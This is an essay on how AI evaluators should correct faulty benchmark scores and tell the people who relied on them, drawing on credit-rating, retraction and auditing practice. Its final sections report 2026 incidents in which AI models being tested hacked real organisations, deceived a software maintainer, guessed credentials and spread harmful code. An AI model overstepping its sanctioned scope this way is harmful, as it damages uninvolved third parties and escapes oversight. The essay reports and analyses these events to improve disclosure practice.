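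A later study, *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022), had less negative results. It measured how much market prices moved when an agency changed a rating, and found that the law's effect depended on how complex the security was. Neither study measured public trust in the agencies.

Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies became more protective of their reputations. If a law punishes an agency for being too optimistic, the agency can protect itself by being too pessimistic. AI evaluators could react the same way if governments penalised them only for missing a danger, and policymakers would then get more false alarms. A duty to publish errors seems less likely to cause this, because it penalises silence about mistakes in either direction.

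The rules have at least made some agencies' mistakes easier to find. CI Ratings, a smaller agency, has a web page for errors that affect its ratings and promises to keep each notice there for at least 12 months. That would be too short for AI results, which forecasters go on using for years, so evaluators should keep their notices up permanently.

### Recalculating, re-grading and re-running

How much work an AI evaluator has to do depends on which part of the method was wrong.

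| What was wrong | What to do again | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The formula that turns grades into a result | The calculation | Saved grades |
| The grader or the answer key | The grading | Saved answers, and transcripts if the model may have cheated |
| The wording of a problem, the settings or the budget | The test itself | Access to the same version of the model |
| A crash that the evaluator scored as a wrong answer | The failed attempts | Access to the same version of the model |

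METR could refit its time horizons in March 2026 because its mistake was in the formula. Recalculating or regrading takes little work and is possible for every model the evaluator has tested, including retired ones. The evaluator should do it for all of them and check for scores that should fall as well as those that should rise, because a lax grader may have accepted wrong answers that nobody complained about.

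Re-running is slower than re-scoring and adds randomness, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. An evaluator must not re-run only the failed attempts, because that gives the model a second try at just the problems it missed. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would then solve 51% of them on average.

Epoch AI needed both methods for the two faulty Tier 4 problems that it fixed on January 23, 2026. For the problem with the faulty grader, it re-graded the saved answers and found that five models had solved it. For the misworded problem, the saved answers were unusable because the models had answered the wrong question. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem only to models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it.

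Each of the 48 private problems is worth about 2.1 percentage points, which gives these increases:

| Model | Re-graded problem | Re-run problem | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Solved | Solved | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | Solved | Solved | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Solved | – | 2.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | Solved | – | 2.1 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | Solved | – | 2.1 points |

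The labels in brackets are reasoning settings, and "xhigh" lets the model think longer than "high". The "high" version solved the reworded problem and the "xhigh" version did not, but this is probably luck, because a gap of one problem between two models means very little even with perfect grading.

An evaluator can sometimes correct the answer key to fit a misworded problem instead of fixing the wording and re-running the problem. Epoch AI could have done this for the misworded public problem that several models had answered correctly as written. It said it chose not to because the public problems are only illustrations. This method works only if the faulty wording still has one definite answer and the problem is still about as hard as intended. Epoch AI did not say whether the Tier 4 problem met these conditions.

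### What the 10% cut-off leaves uncorrected

A model has to solve at least five of the 48 problems to score over 10%. A model that had solved four, for a score of 8.3%, was never tested on the corrected problem. If it would have solved that problem, its score should be 10.4%. If a model had solved only one problem and would also have solved the corrected one, its correct score would be double the published score.

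Most of these scores are probably right anyway, since weak models rarely solve Tier 4 problems. Suppose there were 20 models below the cut-off, each with a 5% chance of solving the corrected problem. Their scores would be too low by an average of 0.1 points, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one was too low by 2.1 points. An error of 2.1 points is about half the standard error of a score of 8%, so it wouldn't change what a careful reader thinks of any particular model.

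The direction of the bias is more worrying than its size. Only models above the cut-off could gain from the re-run, so it could only widen the gap between strong and weak models. One problem makes little difference to a trend, but if an evaluator used the same cut-off to repair ten of the 48 problems, the strongest models could gain up to 21 percentage points that were unavailable to weaker ones, and progress would look faster than it was.

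Cost is a weak reason for the cut-off. Epoch AI limits each attempt to one million tokens, so at $20 per million, running 20 more models on one problem would cost at most $400. Staff time might cost more, especially if some models needed special arrangements to keep the problems private.

A better reason is that many of the older scores were already out of date. Epoch AI had raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens, and it re-ran only some recent, high-performing models. If it had run an older model on the corrected problem with the new budget, that model's score would have combined 47 attempts under the old budget with one under the new. With the old budget, the score would have been consistent but harder to compare with the newest ones.

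The cut-off was therefore reasonable for a table that people mostly use to see which model is ahead, but less suitable for studying progress over time. Outsiders can work out its effects only because Epoch AI disclosed it in the changelog. A label such as "not re-run after the January fix" beside each older score would have helped readers who never open the changelog. Epoch AI could also have dropped the misworded problem from every model's score. This would have left 47 problems for every model and made the scores only about 1% less precise.

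An evaluator that uses a cut-off should re-grade before applying it. If a model that scored 8.3% gains a point from the repaired grader, it rises to 10.4% and qualifies for the re-run. Applying the cut-off to the old scores would exclude that model because of the errors the evaluator is trying to fix.

If a fault affects hundreds of tasks and re-running them all is too expensive, an evaluator could re-run each older model on a random sample. Epoch AI did this for a different reason with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose host kept returning errors. It picked 100 problems at random from Tiers 1–3 and retried them until they all finished. For a model that solves 20% of the problems, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of 4 points, compared with 2.3 for all 290. That is precise enough to show whether the fault changed the score a lot, and the evaluator can save full re-runs for models near a threshold.

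### Models that nobody can test again

The rules for rating agencies mainly cover current ratings, which makes sense because investors rarely need a new grade for a bond that has been repaid. AI evaluators also have to re-score retired models, because those models' scores remain part of the trend lines.

Developers retire models regularly and often replace preview versions within months. Epoch AI's Tier 4 score for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro was 19%, or nine problems out of 48. Three other attempts had crashed even after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The score could have been as high as 25% if those attempts had finished. They left no answers to re-grade, so once Google withdraws that version, outsiders will be unable to find out what it would have scored.

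If a model is no longer available, the evaluator can still calculate how wrong its score might be. Suppose the model solved *k* of *N* problems, and it failed all *f* problems that turned out to be faulty. Its score on a repaired test would be between *k*/*N* and (*k* + *f*)/*N*. With one faulty problem out of 48, the score of a model that solved 12 would be between 25% and 27%, and the evaluator can simply publish that range. With ten faulty problems, the range would be 25% to 46%, which is too wide to be much use.

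The evaluator can also drop the faulty problems. In the second case, the model solved 12 of the 38 sound ones, or 32%. This is a good estimate if the faulty problems were about as hard as the others. The evaluator can check this by comparing newer models' scores on the repaired problems with their scores on the sound ones. If the scores are very different, the evaluator should publish the range as well. To keep comparisons fair, it should score every model on the same 38 problems.

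Neither method helps if the fault affected every attempt, as a wrong setting or a tiny budget would. Estimating the effect from similar models that are still available is risky, because models differ a lot in how much they gain from a larger budget. It would be safer for the evaluator to keep the old score, say whether it is probably too high or too low, and leave it out of trends.

The developer may still have the model after the public has lost access, and could let the evaluator test it again. An evaluator could ask for this in its contract, perhaps for two years after retirement. It could also ask for 60 days' notice before the developer retires a model, so that it can finish planned re-runs. Developers may object that keeping an old model running ties up expensive computers, but a few days of access would usually be enough. If the developer offers to run the test itself, the evaluator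 should choose the settings and receive the full transcripts, because the developer has an interest in the new score.

The EU's six months would be too long for most of this work because developers replace models so quickly. An evaluator could reasonably aim to publish the list of affected results as soon as it confirms the fault, finish re-grading within a week, and finish re-running within a month. The final list should give every result one of four labels: corrected, checked and unchanged, not rechecked, or impossible to recheck. Without those labels, readers can't tell whether the evaluator rechecked an unchanged score.

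## Telling the people who relied on a faulty result

After re-scoring, an evaluator has the right numbers on its website, but an official who copied the old score into a briefing in March has no reason to read the evaluator's changelog in June, so the old score may well appear again in the next briefing.

### How little of the news gets through

Scientific articles rarely acknowledge that a paper they cite has been retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, took 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and searched open-access articles for passages that cited them. They found 13,252 such passages, mostly single sentences, in articles published after the year of the retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction, even though they counted every mention of a paper in an article as acknowledging the retraction if any one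 of them did.

This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that a retracted paper loses more than 80% of its citations. Many scientists learn of the retraction and stop citing the paper, while most of those who keep citing it seem not to know. Hsiao and Schneider found that citations appeared in much the same parts of an article before and after the retraction, which suggests that authors were using the paper as they always had. Citations don't always drop, however. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes 172 clinical trial papers by one author, whose citations changed little after retractions and other editorial notices.

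Publicity helps a lot in spreading word of a retraction, but few corrections to an AI benchmark will ever get as much as the retraction of Andrew Wakefield's article linking a vaccine to autism. *The Lancet* partly retracted the article in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010, with worldwide news coverage. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38% of the works that cited it from 2005 to 2010 mentioned the partial retraction, and 72% of those from 2011 to 2018 mentioned either retraction.

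Officials are also less likely to hear about a correction, because they don't work in the field. Woo and Walsh found that citations after a retraction come more from people outside the paper's field. Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023), in *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature*, found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of retracted research, which is close to some estimates for unretracted research. Positive citations were twice as common as negative ones, and many of them came after the retraction. Some kinds of policy organisation were better at spotting bad research, so an evaluator may need to worry less about a specialist agency than about a minister's speechwriter.

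On Wikipedia, too, editors added about a fifth of 1,181 citations of retracted papers after the retraction without warning readers, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Schneider, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, blame the continued citation of retracted work on unmarked copies on other websites, PDFs that people saved years ago, and reference lists that nobody rechecks. A policy team that keeps reports in a shared folder can go on using a faulty result for the same reasons.

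### The spreadsheet error in the austerity debate

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in "Growth in a Time of Debt" that the economies of advanced countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year, while those of less indebted countries had grown. Politicians used the 90% figure to argue for spending cuts. Paul Ryan, who chaired the US House Budget Committee, cited the paper in a budget plan as conclusive evidence.

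Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin of the University of Massachusetts Amherst obtained the original spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. They also objected to missing years of data and to the way the paper weighted countries, which gave one terrible year in New Zealand as much influence as 19 ordinary years in Britain. With all their changes, average growth above the 90% line was 2.2%. The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference, and most of it came from choices the two sides still disagreed about.

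Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error at once and defended the rest of their analysis. They said that some of the missing data had not been ready in 2010, and that they had chosen the weights to keep a few countries with long spells of high debt from dominating the average. They pointed out that their critics had also found slower growth when debt was above 90% of GDP, and that their own later work put the gap at about one percentage point. They also objected that people had treated an association between debt and growth as a call for austerity.

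The reply was fair about slower growth at high debt, which survived the correction, but weak on the sudden collapse at 90%, which did not. Politicians had quoted the collapse, and a reader who heard only that the "central message" still held could have kept relying on it.

Social Science Space's *The Risks Of Using Research-Based Evidence In Policymaking* (2023) counted 320 citations of the paper in policy documents, from 94 sources in 23 countries, and citations continued after the 2013 critique. Some of these may be criticisms, so the count doesn't show how many officials were misled. Governments also had other reasons to cut spending, including fear of the bond markets. A prompt e-mail from Harvard would probably not have reversed any budgets, though it might have kept the 90% figure out of a few later speeches. Even this article, which is about the risks of bad evidence, appears to get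 the paper's status wrong. It calls the paper retracted, but the authors issued a correction and the journal left the paper in place.

### Labels that travel with the paper

Journals try to warn readers about a faulty paper by attaching a notice to its metadata, the machine-readable record of its title, authors and identification number. Libraries, search engines and databases copy these records from one another, so the warning can reach readers who never visit the journal.

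*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the American standards body NISO (National Information Standards Organization), sets out how to warn readers about a faulty paper. The publisher marks the record, and everyone who passes it on should then show the warning wherever readers view, download or cite the paper. The practical steps listed in Science Editor include putting "RETRACTED:" before the title, watermarking the web page and the PDF, and publishing a separate notice with links between it and the paper. NISO also warns against deleting the old record or giving the notice the same identification number as the paper, because both interfere with the software meant to pass on the warning.

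Two services build on these records. Crossmark is a button on the paper that looks up its current status when a reader clicks it. It works even in a PDF saved years earlier, provided the publisher has updated the record. The Retraction Watch Database held more than 59,000 retractions by May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025), and now belongs to Crossref, which also runs Crossmark. Programs for storing references, such as Zotero, check users' collections against the database and alert them to matches. These alerts are better than a button because they reach readers who don't suspect a problem.

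Retraction notices still don't reach everyone who needs them. Enago, a company that edits scientific papers, cites a list of 49,924 publications that at least one of four big databases had flagged as retracted. All four had flagged only 3% of them, probably partly because no database covers every journal. The standard is also voluntary and recent. In June 2025, *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025) reported that about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, though most of the research behind that figure predates the standard. For evaluators, the main limitation is that the standard doesn't cover ordinary corrections, which will be their most common notice.

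### What reached Our World in Data

AI evaluators have no shared system of this kind, and their scores are easy to copy. Our World in Data, a website of charts for general readers, republishes Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores. An archived data record for its chart, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), lists June 11 as its last update. That was a month after Epoch AI warned of faulty problems on May 11, and one day before the release of version 2. The record still described 350 problems "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians" and didn't mention any errors. It included a model dated May 19, so the site had added at least one score since the warning.

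The archived record predates version 2, so it can't show whether the live chart was later corrected. It lists an update period of 31 days. Without a direct message from Epoch AI, the site could have kept to that schedule and still shown the old scores until mid-July.

The same record did include the disclosure that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to part of it, as the Our World in Data page had in April. This is probably because Epoch AI had put the disclosure, but not the warning, in its standard description of the benchmark, which the site copies. Adding one sentence with the warning to that description might have put it on every site that reuses the text.

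Replacing the scores would have been harder than adding a sentence. Epoch AI first released version 2 scores for only some models and promised scores for Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models soon after, according to posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A site with a long chart of older models had to drop most of them, keep the faulty scores or mix scores from the two versions. Mixing them would have been worst, because the chart would have shown a jump in ability that came partly from repairing the test.

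Epoch AI also republishes other evaluators' results. Its *METR Time Horizons* page takes its numbers directly from METR and explains the method, but doesn't mention the statistical mistake that METR fixed in March 2026. If the numbers update automatically, a reader who had noted 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would later find 12 hours there, with no explanation.

An evaluator can keep a warning with a faulty score by putting it in the data. A downloadable file of scores could have columns for the test version, the score's status ("current", "under review", "corrected" or "withdrawn") and a link to any notice about the score. A site that copies the file then copies the warning too, though its staff still have to decide to display it.

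### What auditors have to do

Auditors can't leave the job to metadata. American auditors of listed companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and PCAOB's *AS 2905* covers an auditor who learns, after signing a report, of facts that would have changed it. If people are still relying on the report and would care about the new facts, the auditor has to act:

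1. Investigate as soon as practicable whether the information is reliable, and discuss it with the client.
2. Advise the client to tell everyone known to be relying on the accounts. If the right figures will take a long time to work out, the client should say at once that nobody should rely on the old ones.
3. Check that the client has actually done so.
4. If the client refuses, tell every member of its board, and explain what will happen next.
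5. Tell the client to stop associating the auditor's report with the accounts, then tell the regulators and every known user not to rely on it.

Auditors rarely know who all the shareholders are, so under the standard they ask the regulator to spread the news. The notice should be precise, factual and free of comments on anyone's motives. If the client won't cooperate and the auditor can't finish investigating, the auditor may simply state that they have learned of information which, if true, means people should no longer rely on the report.

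The PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which takes effect on December 15, 2026, extends these steps to auditors who discover that they never had enough evidence for their opinion and can't get it now. They must act even if nobody has shown that the accounts are wrong. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator that reported no cheating and later realised that nobody had read enough transcripts to know.

When a company itself concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts, it must announce this on a Form 8-K, a public filing for important events. According to the SEC, most 8-Ks are due within four business days. The SEC (2017) lets companies report some other events in a quarterly report instead, if that report is due within the same few days, but they must still make this announcement on a Form 8-K. If the company has already made the announcement, the SEC doesn't require a second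 one when its auditor reaches the same conclusion.

The four days start when the company reaches its conclusion, not when the first sign of trouble appears, so a company can gain time by investigating slowly. An evaluator that copies the rule should also keep its deadline for deciding on error reports.

An evaluator has less excuse than an auditor for waiting to tell people about an error. An auditor can reasonably give the client the first chance to correct faulty accounts, because the accounts belong to the client. But when an evaluator's grader rejects correct answers, the mistake is the evaluator's own, and the evaluator shouldn't rely on the developer to announce it.

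### A notification procedure for evaluators

An evaluator needs a list of the people who use a result before anyone finds an error in it. It can start the list on the day it publishes, with the developer, the officials it briefed, the journalists who called and the websites that asked for the data. It can also offer a sign-up form for corrections and, every few months, search for the result in system cards, news stories and Overton, the database that Social Science Space used for counting policy citations. An AI agent could do most of this searching cheaply. The list will never be complete, but a correction rarely needs to reach everyone, and the most important people to reach are those about to make a decision based on the result.

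Contacting people directly works less well than one would hope. In 2020, researchers e-mailed the teams responsible for 86 medical reviews and clinical guidelines that had relied on retracted trials, and sent up to two monthly reminders. Each e-mail listed the retracted trials and included a copy of the review with them highlighted. About half the recipients replied. A year later, only nine of the publications had any public notice, although the researchers thought the findings of about half would probably change without the retracted trials. Some authors replied that their review was too old to bother with, and others that they didn't have the resources to redo the analysis.

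The researchers randomly chose how many people to contact. They got a reply in 63% of cases when they wrote to up to three authors, compared with 40% when they wrote only to the contact author. Copying in the journal's editor made no difference. An evaluator should therefore write to two or three people in each ministry, especially since officials often change jobs.

Those e-mails left the hardest work, finding out how much the retraction mattered, to the recipient. An evaluator can do that work itself, because it knows both the old and the new result. In the invented case of model Q, whose score rose from 36% to 41%, a message to an official might read:

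> Page 6 of your February briefing says that model Q scored 36% on our hacking test, below the 40% at which its developer has promised extra safeguards. That score was wrong because of a mistake in our code. The correct score is 41%, so please stop using that sentence. We suggest replacing it with "Q scored 41%, just above the developer's threshold, though the margin of error includes lower values." Your paragraph on Q's safeguards is still right. Could you tell us by March 20 whether you will change the briefing?

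The official can act on this in five minutes. The sentence about what is still right matters as much as the correction, because an official told only that the report contains a mistake may discard the whole report, or may ignore the message because most of the report seems fine. Reinhart and Rogoff's reply would have been more useful to officials if it had been this specific about the 90% threshold.

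Each kind of user needs something different:

| Who used the result | What to send | What to check later |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The notice and the list of affected scores | Whether the system card has changed |
| Officials and legislators' staff | The sentence they wrote, with a replacement | Whether the next version of the document uses it |
| Websites and researchers that reuse the data | A corrected file and a list of the changed rows | Whether the live chart shows the new scores |
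| Journalists | The old number, the new number and one line on the cause | Whether the article carries a correction |
| Evaluators that use the same software | A description of the fault and a way to test for it | Whether they have checked their own results |

The evaluator should tell everyone except the developer when it publishes the correction notice, within four business days after confirming the error. Telling some people earlier would let them prepare, but it could also give them an advantage, because a corrected score can affect a developer's share price or its rival's advertising. The developer may need a day or two before publication to check the notice for factual errors. It is also reasonable to give early notice to an official who will vote or sign something before publication, but the evaluator should publish at the same time if it can.

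The evaluator should record the date of each message, who replied and whether the document changed, and send reminders after two weeks and again after six. It could add a line to the public notice, such as "We wrote to 23 organisations, of which 15 have corrected their documents." Publishing only the numbers seems wiser than naming the other eight. Naming them would put more pressure on them, but it would also punish ministries for being on the list, and the next one might not admit to using the evaluator's work.

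All this could take a small organisation several days, so evaluators should keep it for material errors. If they also message a ministry about every misspelt model name, its staff will soon stop opening the messages.

### When the report is confidential and the developer objects

Suppose the report on Q was never public. The evaluator gave it to the developer and to a government institute, and the developer has told journalists that outside testers found Q below its threshold. The evaluator then discovers the grading mistake. The developer, which would now have to add safeguards, cites the confidentiality clause and asks the evaluator to tell nobody.

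Telling the institute is the easier half of the problem. It has already read the confidential report, so sending it the corrected number reveals no new kind of secret. The contract should entitle anyone who was allowed to read the wrong version to read the corrected one. A confidential report also has few readers, so it is possible to reach all of them.

The public never saw the report, but it has heard the developer's account of it. The evaluator could use the auditors' minimal notice here, publishing a single sentence that says its report on Q should no longer be relied on or cited, without revealing anything about how Q works. The notice would still start rumours, and some people would assume something worse than a five-point change. That gives the developer a good reason to agree to a fuller notice, which would end the rumours.

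Before publishing even that sentence, the evaluator should take the dispute to people senior to the staff who objected, as an auditor would. In OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, the natural choice would be the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which already receives the complete report. Board members may see more clearly than a product team how bad it would look if the company had cited a result it knew was wrong.

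An evaluator whose contract forbids all of this is in a much weaker position than an auditor. *AS 2905* applies to every auditor of a listed company, so a client can't avoid it by hiring another firm. Even so, it tells auditors to consult a lawyer, partly because state laws may protect what a client has told them. An evaluator that broke its contract could face a lawsuit it can't afford, and other developers might stop letting outsiders evaluate their models. It should take legal advice, ask whether it may inform a regulator in confidence, and stop working for that developer if it may not. I would not advise breaking the contract over an error of five percentage points, but I might if the mistake hid a serious and immediate danger to the public.

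The right to correct also has to outlast the contract. Otherwise, a developer could block a correction by ending the project. PCAOB's *AI 22* (AI stands for "auditing interpretation") similarly requires an auditor to investigate newly discovered facts even after resigning or being dismissed.

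## Reporting harm caused by the evaluator's own tests

A wrong score harms people who rely on it, but a test itself can endanger people who may never have heard of the evaluator. This happened in 2026, when AI models being tested by two outside evaluators targeted real organisations instead of the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. The evaluators then had to tell the victims, the developers and the public, and they did so in very different ways.

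### AISI's report

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4 with a longer technical paper, says AISI had run hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, such as trying to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

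AISI disclosed that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what they could do at full strength. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. It also listed what it didn't know, including when the main agent understood that its targets were real. It planned an independent review by METR and a check of its own past tests for similar behaviour.

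Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. It told OpenAI on August 3, early enough for OpenAI to publish its own account the next day. But six days is a long time to wait if other evaluators may be testing the same model.

### Irregular's mistake and its four customers

Irregular, which works for several developers, had left a test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. In one test, the invented target company also happened to share a name with a real website. Some models found real systems, mistook them for part of the exercise and broke into them.

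Anthropic discovered this before Irregular did. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past runs in which its models could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

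The other developers followed one at a time. On August 5, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported Meta's incident, citing unnamed sources. According to Shepparton News, Meta confirmed the incident after that report. It would not add details about what its model had done (WUWM, 2026). Google kept quiet until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it in September.

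| Test | Detection | Notice to victims | Notice between evaluator and developer | First public account | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI | July 28 | Before August 4 | AISI told OpenAI on August 3 | August 4, by AISI and OpenAI | METR review planned, past tests under audit |
| Irregular, with Anthropic's models | July 24, by Anthropic | From July 27 | Anthropic told Irregular on July 27 | July 30, by Anthropic | Small correction on August 3, later a fourth incident |
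| Irregular, with OpenAI's models | By July 29 | By August 4 | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | August 4, by OpenAI | – |
| Irregular, with Meta's model | By late July | Date unclear | Irregular told Meta in late July | August 5, by the press and then Meta | – |
| Irregular, with Google's model | By late July | Date unclear | Irregular told Google in late July | September 18, after a newspaper asked | Irregular confirmed that it was the same issue |

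Irregular's own account came in August, after Meta's statement and before Google's.

### What counts as one incident

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular said the cases its customers had disclosed were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one underlying issue in one test scenario. It gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents can share a root cause and still be separate.

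Irregular's description is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular mainly discussed the scenario with the company name and left out the most elaborate case, in which a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

AISI similarly chose to describe its 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one agent, rather than as separate incidents. Few people seem to have minded, probably because AISI also published the number of actions, runs and models, which let readers count in another way if they preferred.

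| What to count | AISI's tests | Irregular's tests, in Anthropic's first account |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a model acted against real targets | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | Not counted |
| Organisations breached | None reported | 3 |

The percentages in such a table can mislead. AISI's rate is 8% and Anthropic's is about 0.004%, but Anthropic's total includes every run that might have reached the internet, not only runs of Irregular's faulty tests. AISI's rate also varies widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 attempts (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for one, out of 35 attempts, and the other five models had none in 44.

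Irregular also gave a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Readers can't turn this into a count without knowing the number of simulations. The rate would allow up to nine cases in 100,000 simulations, or 99 in a million.

The developers' first accounts add up to eight breached organisations: three for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. The true number is probably lower, because Irregular wrote that different developers' models had attacked the same real website. Only Irregular is likely to have all the records needed to work out the total.

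The same confusion appears in public incident trackers. The OECD runs an AI incident monitor with automatically written summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) appear to be two entries for the same event, but one mentions changes to the victim's system and the other states that no damage occurred. A third entry, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines the Meta case with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A legislator's assistant therefore could not find the number of incidents by counting entries.

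An evaluator should publish the number of causes, runs, actions and victims, along with the total number of runs that had the same fault. It can then call all of this one incident. It should also warn that its first count may grow. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic later revised its figures to four incidents in seven runs. Either its first search missed the fourth incident, or that incident was outside the runs it had searched.

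### Who should speak first

Irregular said it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for the customers' own processes. It added that most of its findings were already public through joint work on the customers' disclosures. Irregular had some reason to wait, because the customers owned the models and had their own victims to contact, and an evaluator that surprises its customers may lose them. Contracts may also have prevented Irregular from naming the customers, though it didn't cite any.

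But Google had not commented when Irregular published its post. Irregular confirmed in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) that Google's breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Further down its own post, Irregular wrote more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish. Perhaps it didn't consider Google "relevant" because Google had no plans to disclose.

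In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* had already reported that an Irregular spokesperson would not say whether the problem had affected other clients, because the investigation was still going on. According to Irregular's later account, it knew about Google by then. Irregular did not lie by declining to answer, and confidentiality may have required it to decline, but its silence left the public with an incomplete picture for another six weeks.

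The order of announcements also affected what people thought had gone wrong. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of four models would suggest something about AI, whereas one badly configured test environment is a problem with a supplier. For seven weeks, the news looked more like four separate losses of control.

The evaluator should disclose the fault on the same day as the first developer does, because only the evaluator knows how many of its customers are affected. It could tell all of them at once, set a common disclosure date about a week away, and publish its own account on that date whether or not they are ready. If a contract forbids naming customers, the evaluator can state how many developers the fault affected and leave each to identify itself. Readers would then try to guess the names, since there are only a handful of likely candidates, and a developer might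 resent the pressure. Some developers might prefer evaluators that keep quiet, which is a good reason to put the common date in a shared standard that every evaluator follows.

In August, such standards had been promised but not yet set. OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers notify each other of incidents, and would bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to discuss shared practices. Irregular promised a white paper on running these tests safely but gave no publication date.

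### How soon to tell people, and Google's reason for not doing so

Evaluators should notify victims first, because victims may need to replace stolen passwords. Anthropic confirmed its incidents on a Friday and told the victims on Monday. Most companies would have taken longer, but the victims would probably have preferred to hear on Saturday. An evaluator could aim to contact victims within 24 hours of confirming a break-in, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

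The public can wait a little longer. AISI took seven days from detection to publication, and Anthropic took six. Both published before finishing their investigations and listed the open questions. A week therefore seems feasible, at least for an organisation with their resources.

However, early publication could lead criminals to a victim that hasn't yet repaired its systems. Irregular wrote that the website its models attacked lacked several common protections. Anthropic avoided this danger by leaving out the victims' names, so it could publish before it had reached the third organisation. It also held back most transcripts to protect the victims, and promised to release a lightly redacted one from the software case.

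Google had a different reason for not disclosing its incident publicly. Its Gemini model had guessed credentials and entered three companies' websites in May, and Google learned of this at the end of July. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reports by The Verge and the *Wall Street Journal*, says Google called the episode "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, which would mean that the model had pursued goals its makers didn't intend. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that the model stopped in all three instances and had acted appropriately. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the hacks did not require public disclosure.

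Google's reasoning has some merit. Security teams often handle minor intrusions privately with the victim, and people would learn little from a public notice about every guessed password. If Gemini really did stop as soon as it detected its mistake, its case was milder than some of Anthropic's.

However, unauthorised access to an outsider's system should be enough to require disclosure, whether or not the model was misaligned. A company whose website an AI has entered without permission has a problem whatever the AI believed. Anthropic initially made a similar diagnosis to Google's, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but still disclosed them. By early August, the public was also trying to judge how widespread the problem was, and Google's silence made it look less widespread.

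The press criticized Google mainly for the delay. In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot added that Google had kept it quiet for months. Months had passed since the hacks in May, but Google had known about them for only about seven weeks.

### Legislators and regulators respond

Two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She thanked Meta for sharing preliminary findings, then asked for much of what it had left out, including a time-stamped timeline, when it notified the victims, whether it told any federal agency, and whether there had been earlier incidents that it hadn't disclosed. She set a deadline of September 7 and called for federal testing standards and disclosure duties.

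The letter also shows how an official can misread a series of partial disclosures. It refers to models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access from several closed test environments. That fits OpenAI's Hugging Face case, in which models did break out, but in Irregular's tests the connection was already open, as stated elsewhere in the letter. The distinction matters for legislation because a rule against careless set-up would address Irregular's mistake but might do little about a model that can break out of a well-built environment. A joint account that distinguished the cases might have prevented the confusion.

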